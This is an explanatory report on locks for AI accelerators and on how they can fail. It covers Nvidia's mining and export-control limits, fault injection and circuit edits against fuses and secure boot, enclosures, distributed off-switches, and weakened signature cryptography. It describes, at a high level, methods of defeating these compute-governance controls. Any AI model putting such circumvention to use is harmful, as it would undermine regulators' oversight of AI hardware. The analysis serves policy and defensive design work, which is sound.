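On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that helps customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Bloomberg sees the wider compliance plan as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

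Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Nvidia, which is about as many as a single frontier developer may use to train one model. The tool depends on customers taking part. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America.

Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also said the company was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

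Nvidia publicly supports verifying location, but this does not imply support for a lock, since Fleet Intelligence helps an auditor find a chip and an offline licence would let a regulator stop it from working. Nvidia's earlier objection that kill switches create single points of failure applies much more to the licence than to the location tool. Nvidia also has not publicly confirmed Representative Foster's account that it could build the tracking described in the Chip Security Act, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia's representatives never put this in writing.

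## Two limits already built into Nvidia chips

Nvidia has sold chips with built-in limits that many owners would have liked to remove. In 2021 it halved the speed at which the RTX 3060, a gaming card, could mine a cryptocurrency. In 2022 it began selling Chinese customers the A800, a data-centre accelerator with slower links to other chips. Nvidia's software removed the mining limit within three weeks of the card going on sale, but there is no known public report of anyone removing the limit on the A800's links.

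Neither limit was a safety rule, but the buyers had the chips and a financial reason to defeat the limits, as the owners of chips with safety firmware might.

### The mining limit on the RTX 3060

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Miners compete by computing digests, or hashes, so they judge a card by its hash rate. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), Nvidia announced that the RTX 3060's drivers would look for specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50% when they found them. Nvidia also launched a separate line of processors for miners, so the limit helped it divide its market, as AMD's limit on the Radeon HD 6950 had.

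The RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining applied from the first day of sale. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports that Nvidia said it was not slowing cards people already owned. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver* reports that Nvidia also said RTX 3060 owners could not avoid the limit by installing an older driver.

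A driver runs on the owner's computer, so an owner might be able to edit out a limit that existed only in the driver. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* quotes a reply to this concern on Twitter from Nvidia's head of communications, Bryan Del Rizzo, who described "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS". In a handshake, components check one another before they work together.

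Nvidia did not publish the details, but *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) describes signature checks on both the driver and the card's BIOS. The card should therefore reject a driver edited to remove the limit.

### The driver that removed it

In March 2021 Nvidia released driver 470.05 to software developers and to members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. The driver lacked part of the code that enforced the limit. The hardware site HardwareLuxx tested it with different versions of the card's BIOS, and HEXUS reported the results, in millions of hashes per second:

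| Driver | Card's BIOS | Hash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 21.7 |
| 470.05 | Special | 35 |
| 470.05 | Standard | 41 |

The standard driver had therefore been cutting the rate by about 47%, close to the figure Nvidia had announced. To get the fastest result, an owner only had to install a driver that Nvidia had made, without changing the card's firmware.

Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development which removes the hash rate limiter" and withdrew it, but other websites already had copies.

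Signature checks could not help because the driver came from Nvidia. A valid signature can't show whether the key holder meant to approve everything in the code.

Rollback protection would not have helped at first either, because 470.05 was newer than the card's launch drivers. A later release could in principle have blocked 470.05, but miners could have declined to install it. The driver also had no expiry date, so Smith expected it to work indefinitely, and he told a reader that its release was "a mistake that they can never undo".

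The limit relied on several separate checks, so this one mistake did not remove it entirely. HEXUS reported that the driver lifted the limit on only one RTX 3060 per computer. Smith notes that some other checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer, and that the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Smith estimates that a hobbyist could earn about $5 a day from an unrestricted card, but a mining business with many cards in each machine gained much less.

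Nvidia's statement also implies that its engineers had working code for turning the limit off, probably for testing. The mistake would have mattered less if cards sold to the public could not run that code. For example, Nvidia could have signed it with a separate development key and used a fuse setting to make only test cards accept that key. A manufacturer's internal test versions of safety firmware are as dangerous as a stolen key if ordinary chips accept them.

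### How the mining limit ended

Despite the accident, Nvidia later halved the hash rate of newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate", according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*. Independent programmers eventually wrote mining software that bypassed the limit without Nvidia's help.

Nvidia reportedly removed the limit in October 2022. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that an RTX 3080 Ti owner installed driver 522.25 and measured 112 million hashes per second, double the card's usual rate. The release notes did not mention the change. eTeknix reported a similar result for an RTX 3060. The evidence comes from users' tests, but they covered two models, and both reached full speed.

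Ethereum had switched a few weeks earlier to proof of stake, which does not use mining, so the limit no longer had much purpose. TechPowerUp suggested that Nvidia wanted to clear its stock of older cards.

It is reasonable to lift a restriction that has outlived its purpose, but Nvidia could apparently do so through a routine driver update, and the public found out only because owners tested their cards. If a safety rule depended on the same kind of software, a regulator would need to examine each release before the manufacturer signed it, or hold a second signing key.

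### The A800 and the words "programmable to have"

Nvidia made the A800 in response to US export controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the Commerce Department that runs those controls, published a rule requiring a licence to send certain advanced chips to China. The rule's main entry for AI chips covered those that met two conditions.

The first threshold was for the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory. The rule applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second threshold was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

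Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The A800 was nearly the same chip, and Lenovo Press lists its deep-learning speed as 312 trillion operations per second. Nvidia gives that figure for 16-bit numbers, so the A800's score was:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A800 was therefore over the processing threshold. It fell outside the rule only because Nvidia had cut the speed of NVLink, which connects its GPUs, from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

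The word "programmable" meant that the cut would take a chip outside the rule only if customers could not reverse it by programming. If Nvidia had sold an A100 with a software setting of 400 that the customer could raise to 600, the chip would have shipped at a permitted speed but still been "programmable to have" the controlled speed. Nvidia would then have needed a licence for each export to China, and the bureau had said it would presume against granting most of them.

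Nvidia's public statement closely followed the rule's wording. A spokesperson said the A800 always met the US government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*.

The test was less strict than this makes it sound. The entry did not define "programmable" or specify whose programming counted. The bureau may have been thinking partly of field-programmable logic devices, chips whose circuits the buyer configures, since its notes list them among the chips covered. In another note, the bureau told exporters to assume that a chip's transfer rate was the highest its manufacturer claimed "in a manual or brochure". An exporter could therefore take the speed from Nvidia's documents, and the entry did not require anyone to test whether a determined owner could raise it.

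### How Nvidia fixed the speed

Nvidia has not published how it fixes the A800's limit. When the chip appeared, HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* compared this limit with the mining limit but could only guess at the mechanism. In 2023 Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 for China. According to Data Center Dynamics, the company also declined to disclose exactly how those two chips differed. Data Center Dynamics repeated an early report that the H800's links ran at about 300 gigabytes per second, but the figure was actually 400, compared with 900 for the H100.

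The A100 has 12 NVLink connections of 50 gigabytes per second each, and the H100 has 18. Eight would carry 400 gigabytes per second on either chip, so Nvidia probably left those eight at full speed and disabled the rest.

That still doesn't reveal what keeps the others disabled. Nvidia could have blown fuses, left out physical connections when it packaged the chip, or used signed firmware. A customer without Nvidia's signing key could not reprogram the chip in any of these cases, so the company's statement is consistent with all of them. But Nvidia could use an update to lift a limit set in signed firmware, as it apparently did with the mining limit, and probably could not do so for one that depends on locked fuses or missing connections.

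### The rule changes, but the chips do not

In October 2023 the US government dropped the condition on link speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that some chips outside the old rule "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it controlled. Under the new rule a chip needed a licence if its processing score was at least 4,800. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 also needed one if that score was high enough relative to its silicon area.

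The A800's score of 4,992 put it over the first threshold. Nvidia (2023) told investors on 17 October that chips including the A800 and H800 now required export licences for China. The rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but the government then told Nvidia that the requirement applied immediately, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*.

The bureau removed the speed condition, including the phrase "programmable to have". (The published rule is confusing on this point because the bureau says in a reply to one commenter that it "retains this parameter". The new text contains no such condition, and the bureau confirmed the removal in its press release.) After that, whether Nvidia had permanently fixed the A800's link speed no longer mattered under this entry.

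A800s already in Chinese data centres kept their old limit on link speed after the government ended that condition. The government now wanted to restrict processing power instead, but the new rule could not reduce the processing power of those chips.

Nvidia later sold a workstation version of the A800 in North America, a plan described in CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800*. The card kept the lower speed, which Nvidia's datasheet lists as 400 gigabytes per second. Buyers there could also use the unrestricted A100, so Nvidia did not need the limit to comply with the export rule. Nvidia may have been unable to restore the speed, or it may have preferred to sell the card as it was.

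### What DeepSeek did with the H800

As of December 2026, there was no known public report of anyone restoring the full link speed of an A800 or H800. This is weak evidence that no one has done it, because a company that had unlocked its chips would have good reasons to keep quiet. The behaviour of one large user is stronger evidence.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model on H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second as a challenge for demanding work and explains how the company designed around it. During training, its engineers avoided tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic in each layer of a model among several chips that then have to exchange partial results constantly. They also arranged the work so that the chips could keep calculating while data was in transit.

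Each server had eight fast network cards, one per GPU, to make up for some of the lost speed. A card of this type carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second in each direction. Nvidia's NVLink figures add both directions together, so the cut had removed 250 gigabytes per second each way from every GPU. The network could replace at most a fifth of that.

DeepSeek had physical access to the chips, engineers who understood them well and a strong reason to want the missing speed, yet it treated the limit as fixed. It may have tried to remove the limit and failed, or decided that working around it was cheaper than experimenting on expensive hardware. In either case, the limit led a capable owner to redesign its training.

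The limit on the A800 and H800 did not prevent DeepSeek from training a powerful model. This suggests that a rule can fail even when the lock enforcing it is never broken, because the government had limited something that skilled engineers could work around.

### Comparing the two limits

Nobody outside Nvidia can say how much of the A800's limit is in hardware, so the evidence doesn't show that a software limit failed and a hardware limit held. The two cases also differ in several other ways that could explain the results.

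| | RTX 3060 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit did | Detected Ethereum mining and slowed it | Capped link speed for every program |
| Where Nvidia put it | Driver, silicon and firmware | Not published |
| Main cost to Nvidia if it failed | Embarrassment and fewer cards for gamers | Possible loss of licence-free sales to China |
| Typical owner | Gamers and miners, who often publish test results | Companies, which have reasons for secrecy |
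| Known removal | March 2021, by accident; October 2022, reportedly by a new driver | None |

The mining limit was harder to enforce than the A800's cap on link speed, which applies to every program. It had to recognise one kind of computation among all the programs that a card might run, so miners could look for ways to disguise their work. Of the proposed safety rules, a cap on cluster size resembles the A800's limit, while a rule against a particular use of AI would share the mining limit's difficulty.

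Nvidia's incentives also differed. It could sell an RTX 3060 to a miner as easily as to a gamer, so a failure of the mining limit did not threaten its short-term revenue. But its access to a major market depended on the A800's limit, which may have made it more careful with that chip, whatever mechanism it chose.

The mining case still refutes the claim that a signature check makes a restriction safe from removal, because Nvidia accidentally supplied a counterexample. The A800 can't prove that a manufacturer can make a limit permanent, because an unlocked chip might exist that no one has reported.

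A law on safety firmware could copy the idea behind "programmable to have" by treating any chip with a removable limit as if it had no limit. The manufacturer would then have a commercial reason to make the lock work. To cover mistakes like Nvidia's in 2021, the law would have to count the manufacturer's own updates as a way of removing the limit. It would also have to require independent testing of the chips, because a brochure can't show how a limit is locked in place.

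## How far write-once memory resists physical tampering

An independent test of a locked limit would have to cover both the fuse that stores the limit and the circuits that read the fuse, compare its value with another and act on the result. Someone with physical access to the chip can interfere with any of those steps without changing the fuse.

### From a stored bit to a decision

Caliptra, for example, copies the key fingerprint from its fuses into ordinary registers and compares it with one it has just computed. The processor continues if the two match and reports an error if they don't.

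Only the fuses in that sequence are write-once. It is infeasible to find another key list that matches the 384-bit fingerprint they hold, but the result of the comparison is in effect a single bit in an ordinary circuit. If that bit is wrong, the length of the fingerprint no longer matters. A designer can make a wrong result less likely, but not impossible, by repeating the comparison and keeping several copies of the result.

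Writing a fuse also depends on ordinary circuitry. A licence counter made of antifuses can never go down, but it must also go up reliably to be useful. Petrie notes that writing an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the security circuit, which an attacker may be able to disable. The chip could read the counter back and run only if it had gone up, but an attacker could try to disturb that check too.

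### Ways around an intact bit

An attacker can disrupt secure boot's firmware check with a brief electrical or optical disturbance, which may make the chip miscalculate. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) call this the most common physical attack on secure boot and say that a chip without specific defences can end up accepting unsigned firmware. The attack doesn't damage the fuses, and because secure boot repeats its check at every start, the attacker would probably have to repeat the disturbance each time.

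An attacker can also change the chip's wiring so that a check always passes or a counter's signal no longer reaches the circuit that halts the processor. A successful change is permanent, but each chip requires delicate work that may ruin it.

A third possibility is replacing parts. The simplest case is swapping a socketed ROM, which fuses inside the processor prevent. But an accelerator also relies on memory, network hardware and sometimes a separate security chip, and an owner might replace one of those with a more permissive version.

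Finally, an attacker may only need to read the chip. Reading it could defeat attestation and location reports, which rely on a private key, but not a licence check, which needs only a public one.

### What researchers have tested on accelerators

Nvidia's most thoroughly documented protection for its accelerators is confidential computing. Its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a report from RAND, a US research organisation, which found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

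Little public testing shows how much this matters in practice. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing defences against tampering had not yet been extensively tested on the high-performance chips used for AI training. Much of the research is about smart cards and microcontrollers, which use little power, while an accelerator draws hundreds of watts and combines several pieces of silicon in one package. Results from either kind of chip may not apply to the other. O'Gara and colleagues expect tests on high-performance chips to be difficult without the chip designers' help, and suggest starting with field-programmable chips.

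Some public tests exist. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists a 2022 study of electromagnetic leakage from Nvidia GPUs, which examines what an eavesdropper can learn rather than whether a lock resists attack. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on systems running language models, but that most if not all involved ordinary chips. It is unclear whether anyone has published a physical test of the fuses or secure boot in a data-centre accelerator, though manufacturers may have done such tests privately.

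### The argument from scale

Petrie acknowledges in the design paper that the 2024 firmware licence is open to physical attack. Petrie argues that an attack needing expensive equipment and careful work on every chip may unlock one accelerator but would be hard to apply reliably to thousands, and the design is meant to stop large-scale use.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose one attempt takes a machine and its operator a full day, and half the attempts destroy the chip. To free 10,000 accelerators, an attacker would need:

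10,000 ÷ 0.5 = 20,000 attempts

20,000 machine-days ÷ 365 ≈ 55 machine-years

The attacker would also have ruined 10,000 accelerators. A buyer who has gone to the trouble of smuggling chips is unlikely to accept that.

The argument is weaker against an attacker with enough machines, since 55 of them could finish the job in a year. O'Gara and colleagues observe that instruments for imaging and editing chips are getting cheaper, though they give no figures for how fast. Chip factories also need good ways to find faults in their products, and those methods help attackers too. Cheaper equipment wouldn't reduce the number of ruined chips, but practice might. The main adversary Petrie considers is a clandestine project with a billion dollars, which is $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, so an attack can be very expensive by laboratory standards and still fit the budget.

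Researchers disagree about whether a government could tamper with chips at scale, and neither side has tests to settle the question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, even for a highly capable state. Petrie and Aarne are less confident. They imagine a state that openly breaks a treaty, assigns thousands of experts and sets up a systematic process for disabling the protection across its accelerators. Whether that would work depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost per chip, and they say the cost per chip is difficult to estimate.

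Some evidence suggests that simpler physical modifications can be done at scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Rebuilding a circuit board is much easier than editing a chip, so these reports are better evidence for the feasibility of replacing parts at scale than of altering silicon.

The argument from scale also fails when an attacker can reuse the result of one attack on other chips. If many chips share a secret, an attacker needs to extract it only once. Someone who physically opens one accelerator might also discover a firmware flaw and write a program that exploits it on all the others. The protection therefore depends on each chip having its own secrets as well as on the difficulty of the laboratory work.

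### Enclosures that detect opening

A secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator with a barrier that can detect damage. Designers can embed a fine mesh of conductors in the walls and measure its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through it. They can also fill the enclosure with radio waves and monitor the reflections for changes. Extra sensors can detect unusual temperatures, radiation or voltages.

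*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that the device erase its keys when its sensors detect an attack. That protects secrets but may not stop an attacker who only wants the arithmetic circuits, so the proposal also includes an option to disable the AI chip permanently by blowing many of its fuses. Petrie and Aarne describe a version with thousands or millions of antifuses throughout an accelerator, which runs only while they are in a particular pattern. Once the device changes that pattern, an attacker can't restore it because antifuses are write-once. The manufacturer would have to build this design into the chip. For accelerators already in use, Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that destroy the chip with excess voltage.

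The sensors and the response both need power, even while the accelerator is being shipped. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues say that a battery-backed circuit usually monitors such enclosures and that drawbacks often hinder their adoption. A device can instead do without the battery by deriving a key from measurements of tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Damage to the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer reconstruct the key. However, deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The key also has to unlock something the accelerator needs to run. If that is firmware common to every accelerator, a single leaked copy could defeat the protection on all of them.

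Enclosures have a better test record than the other defences, but on cryptographic processors, not AI accelerators. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under the US FIPS 140 standard, all from IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think nation states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

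jonathan h, in a recruitment post for TamperSec, a company that develops enclosures for AI hardware, writes that its product prevents "nanometer modifications at AI chips". A job advertisement is not evidence that it does.

### Cooling, repairs and false alarms

An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the barrier. If the barrier lies between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds both, air or liquid has to cross it, and every opening is a possible way in for an attacker. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metallised foam that blocks any straight path, or keeping the coolant in a sealed loop that releases its heat at the wall.

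Repairs are a harder problem, because technicians can't open the enclosure without triggering its defenses against attackers. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Some of these, though not all, probably would have required opening a server.

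One solution is to put spare accelerators inside each enclosure and leave the broken ones where they are. This works well when every chip connects through a central switch, but less well in a grid such as Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Bigger enclosures are also quicker to design, but an attacker who opens one gains access to everything in it.

False alarms matter because there are so many chips. If each of 100,000 enclosures gave one false alarm per century, the site would have:

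100,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day

If the response to suspected tampering were to destroy the chip, the owner would lose 1% of its accelerators every year to mistakes. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would typically tolerate a total cost increase of only 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it. A gentler response, such as pausing the chip until an inspector visits, would reduce the losses but give an attacker more time.

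Where inspectors can visit, the data centre itself could be the barrier to tampering. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on guards, access controls and wiring inspections, without requiring in-depth examination of the silicon. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes tamper-evident security cameras that outside parties can view. Both approaches would be cheaper for existing chips than sealing each one in a box, but neither can protect a smuggled accelerator.

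### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie's 2025 embedded off-switch distributes thousands of small "security blocks" through the accelerator, so there is no outer barrier for an attacker to breach. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as routing data or adding numbers.

Like Petrie's fallback design for firmware, each block generates a random number for the regulator to sign and stops working when the allowance in the signed licence runs out. The main design keeps no record of past licences, so it needs no fuses. A variant counts licences in antifuses and would need about 2,000 bits per block for daily licences over five years.

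Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. For an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the calculation is:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

This assumes that a given share of the transistors takes up the same share of the chip's area, which is good enough for a rough estimate.

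In most computer security, the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Petrie's design tries to reverse this, since an attacker would have to defeat a majority of the blocks, and perhaps all of them, without damaging the circuits around them. Suppose an attacker had a 99% chance of defeating any one block cleanly and had to defeat 1,000. If the attempts were independent, the chance of freeing the whole chip would be:

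0.99<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

Nobody has measured the 99% figure, and the assumption that the blocks are independent is even more doubtful. Identical blocks share the same flaws, so an attack that worked on one might work on all of them at once. Petrie proposes varying the timing of the checks and mixing several designs with different cryptography, so that no single attack would defeat every block.

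The design also assumes that a chip with a few dead blocks is useless. Manufacturers routinely sell chips with some faulty units switched off, so the blocks would have to control functions that the rest of the chip can't work around. Petrie would have auditors check that every path for data or calculation in the layout passes through several blocks.

Based on smart cards and payment terminals, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the estimated 40,000 transistors per block would be tight once a designer adds protection against leaked signals and deliberate disturbances. This problem seems manageable, because even if each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of the H100's total. The extra power and design work might be more of a problem, and a fault in the blocks could stop a legitimate customer's chip from working.

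Petrie also argues that the smallest features on advanced chips are finer than most common editing tools can resolve, and cites research on the limits of those tools. This part of the case has the most experimental support, but the research concerns the tools, not an attack on a security block. The rest of the case is reasoning about the design. Petrie's paper reports no prototype, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

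Extra blocks do not help if someone sabotages the design before manufacture, because the factory would then copy the weakness into every chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this as a more serious threat from governments than attacks on individual chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey's conclusion that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with the audited design. Cheaper imaging equipment would help these inspectors as well as attackers.

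## What permanence costs when code, cryptography or rules must change

A lock that withstood every physical attack would also stop people who had good reasons to change what it protects. A manufacturer may find a flaw in its boot code, mathematicians may learn to forge the signatures a chip accepts, or a government may realise that it limited the wrong thing, as happened with the A800's link speed. Anyone who makes part of a chip permanent risks needing to change it for one of these reasons while the chip is still in use.

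For frontier AI, that may be only a few years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an older generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. But chips too slow to train frontier models can still run existing ones, and a smuggler with few alternatives might keep them much longer.

### Flaws that no update can remove

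In April 2018 Nvidia confirmed a flaw in the boot ROM of its Tegra X1 and earlier Tegra chips. Someone who plugged a cable into an affected device could bypass secure boot and run unapproved code. The affected products included the Nintendo Switch, Google's Pixel C tablet and Nvidia's own Shield TV. Nvidia said that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely, and that its newer Tegra chips and its GPUs did not have it.

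Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million Switches by the end of March 2018. No update could repair the boot ROM in any of them, so Nintendo could fix the flaw only in consoles it had not yet made.

The fuses that the Switch had blown to prevent rollback stayed blown, but an owner could use the flaw to run code that ignored them. Nvidia's reassurance about remote attacks would not help a regulator worried about the chip's owner. Hobbyists could repeat the attack at home, so the cost of laboratory work did not limit how widely it was used.

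Intel had a similar problem with its Management Engine, the separate processor that O'Gara and colleagues mention as a possible model for monitoring AI chips. In May 2019 Intel published an advisory about a flaw in the engine and released firmware updates. In March 2020 the security company Positive Technologies reported that the underlying mistake was in the engine's boot ROM. The updates could block a known way of exploiting it, but the mistake would remain in nearly every Intel chipset of the previous five years. Only Intel's newest generation had corrected code.

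Fixed code also has to withstand attackers whose tools keep improving. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could autonomously find and exploit vulnerabilities. A manufacturer can use such a model to check a boot ROM before production, but five years later the accelerator's owner can use a better one to attack the same code.

All this is a reason to keep the permanent code small. The RP2350's boot ROM holds 32 kilobytes. A one-megabyte firmware image is 32 times as large, so at the same rate of flaws per kilobyte, putting the whole image in ROM would mean 32 times as many permanent flaws. Small code is also easier to review thoroughly. The Tegra and Intel cases show that a small boot ROM can still contain a serious mistake, so a regulator would need a plan for chips it can no longer trust, such as refusing to renew their licences.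 Refusing renewal only works if the flaw doesn't also let the owner skip the licence check.

### Fuses reserved for small corrections

Some chips have a way to correct boot ROM without replacing it. The designer reserves fuses for patches, and each patch records a location in the ROM and a replacement for its contents. When the processor reads that location, a circuit supplies the replacement instead.

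If a patch uses 16 bits for the location and 16 for the replacement, 12 patches take:

12 × (16 + 16) = 384 bits

That takes up as much space as a key fingerprint. A dozen replacements might add a missing check or skip a dangerous feature, but they could not add a new signature method, which takes thousands of instructions.

The Tegra X1 has patch fuses, and Switches made from about mid-2018 left the factory with a correction in those fuses. Nintendo could not send the same correction to consoles it had already sold, because the factory had locked their fuses at the end of production.

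Leaving the patch fuses unlocked would have allowed a repair, but it would also have let anyone who gained write access to them alter the first code the chip runs. An attacker might use one patch to remove the signature check.

A designer could leave the patch fuses open but have the boot ROM accept only patches signed by the manufacturer. This would keep ordinary owners out while allowing repairs, but the manufacturer could also change code that was supposed to be permanent. The scheme would also fail if the flaw were in the code that checks the patches. For a safety rule, the choice probably depends on whether the regulator is more worried about the manufacturer changing its mind, which locked fuses guard against, or having made a mistake, which open fuses allow it to fix.

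### When mathematicians weaken the signature method

The boot ROM contains the code that checks signatures, so the signature method is as permanent as that code. A chip can cancel a stolen key and switch to a spare, but the spare has to use a method the boot ROM already supports. If someone discovers how to forge signatures under that method, every key that uses it becomes useless.

Such a discovery would be worse than a physical attack on one accelerator, because a single forged release would run on every chip that trusts the same key. The forger would not have to touch a chip or break into the manufacturer.

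An attacker can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it years later, once someone breaks the encryption method. Recording a firmware signature offers no such benefit, because a forged signature is useful only while some chip still accepts it. But if a chip's signature-checking method is fixed and someone breaks it, the chip will accept forgeries for the rest of its working life.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics.

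The companies also said that the weaknesses "have always existed". A boot ROM that uses an affected method was therefore vulnerable when it left the factory, even though nobody knew. A chip maker can't tell from the statement whether its products are affected, but Anthropic and OpenAI take the problem seriously enough to have brought forward their own move to post-quantum methods by several years, to the first half of 2027.

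They can make that move mostly by changing software, but code in silicon can't be changed that way. Three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the cryptographic rules for US military and intelligence systems, had urged those systems' operators to speed up. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency gave priority to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because they may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". Some equipment may need replacing. Keenan Skelly, who runs a security company, told gHale that patching can't move such equipment to post-quantum cryptography.

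### Doubts about the newer methods

Even a post-quantum method fixed permanently in the boot ROM could weaken. ML-DSA, one of NIST's new signature standards, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November 2026, Anthropic released an attack on such problems, which it says is unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind ML-DSA over the long run.

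The attack is nowhere near practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, concluded that using the attack on the current standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. It would also need a large quantum computer. The group is worried because larger keys would add much less security against this attack than cryptographers had believed, and it expects others to improve the attack soon.

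The cryptographers advise organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would break the older methods. They also recommend using the highest security level each application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that methods can be replaced quickly. Designers of a boot ROM can follow all of this advice except the recommendation on quick replacement.

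Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was affected. If a manufacturer had built HAWK into a chip as its only signature method, it could not have fixed the chips it had already sold.

### How Caliptra prepares

The manufacturer signs each Caliptra release with both a conventional elliptic-curve signature and a post-quantum one. A fuse setting selects the post-quantum method, which is either ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, or LMS. A forger has to defeat both signatures, so the chip would still be protected if the conventional one failed.

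LMS depends on a hash function, as do Caliptra's digests and key fingerprints. A weakness in hash functions serious enough to break LMS might well break the fingerprints too, so LMS adds little mathematical risk beyond what the chip already has.

The inconvenience falls on the manufacturer. An LMS key is a large collection of one-time keys, and each can safely sign only one release. A collection of 2<sup>15</sup>, one of the standard sizes, allows:

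2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 signatures

At one release a week, the one-time keys would last 630 years, but the manufacturer has to keep track of which ones it has used. If it restores its signing machine from an old backup, the machine may use a key again, and an attacker who sees both signatures might then be able to forge a third. Petrie's licence counter has to prevent the same replay problem in a chip. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) says that companies normally run signing machines in pairs and back up their keys, and that the NSA had agreed to look at how they could export keys safely.

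Caliptra's ROM can only include signature-checking methods that existed when it was finished. Rewritable firmware might add a newer method for checking whatever it loads next, but a forger who can fake the old signatures could replace the first piece of firmware, including the code that makes the newer check.

### The US timetable for signing firmware

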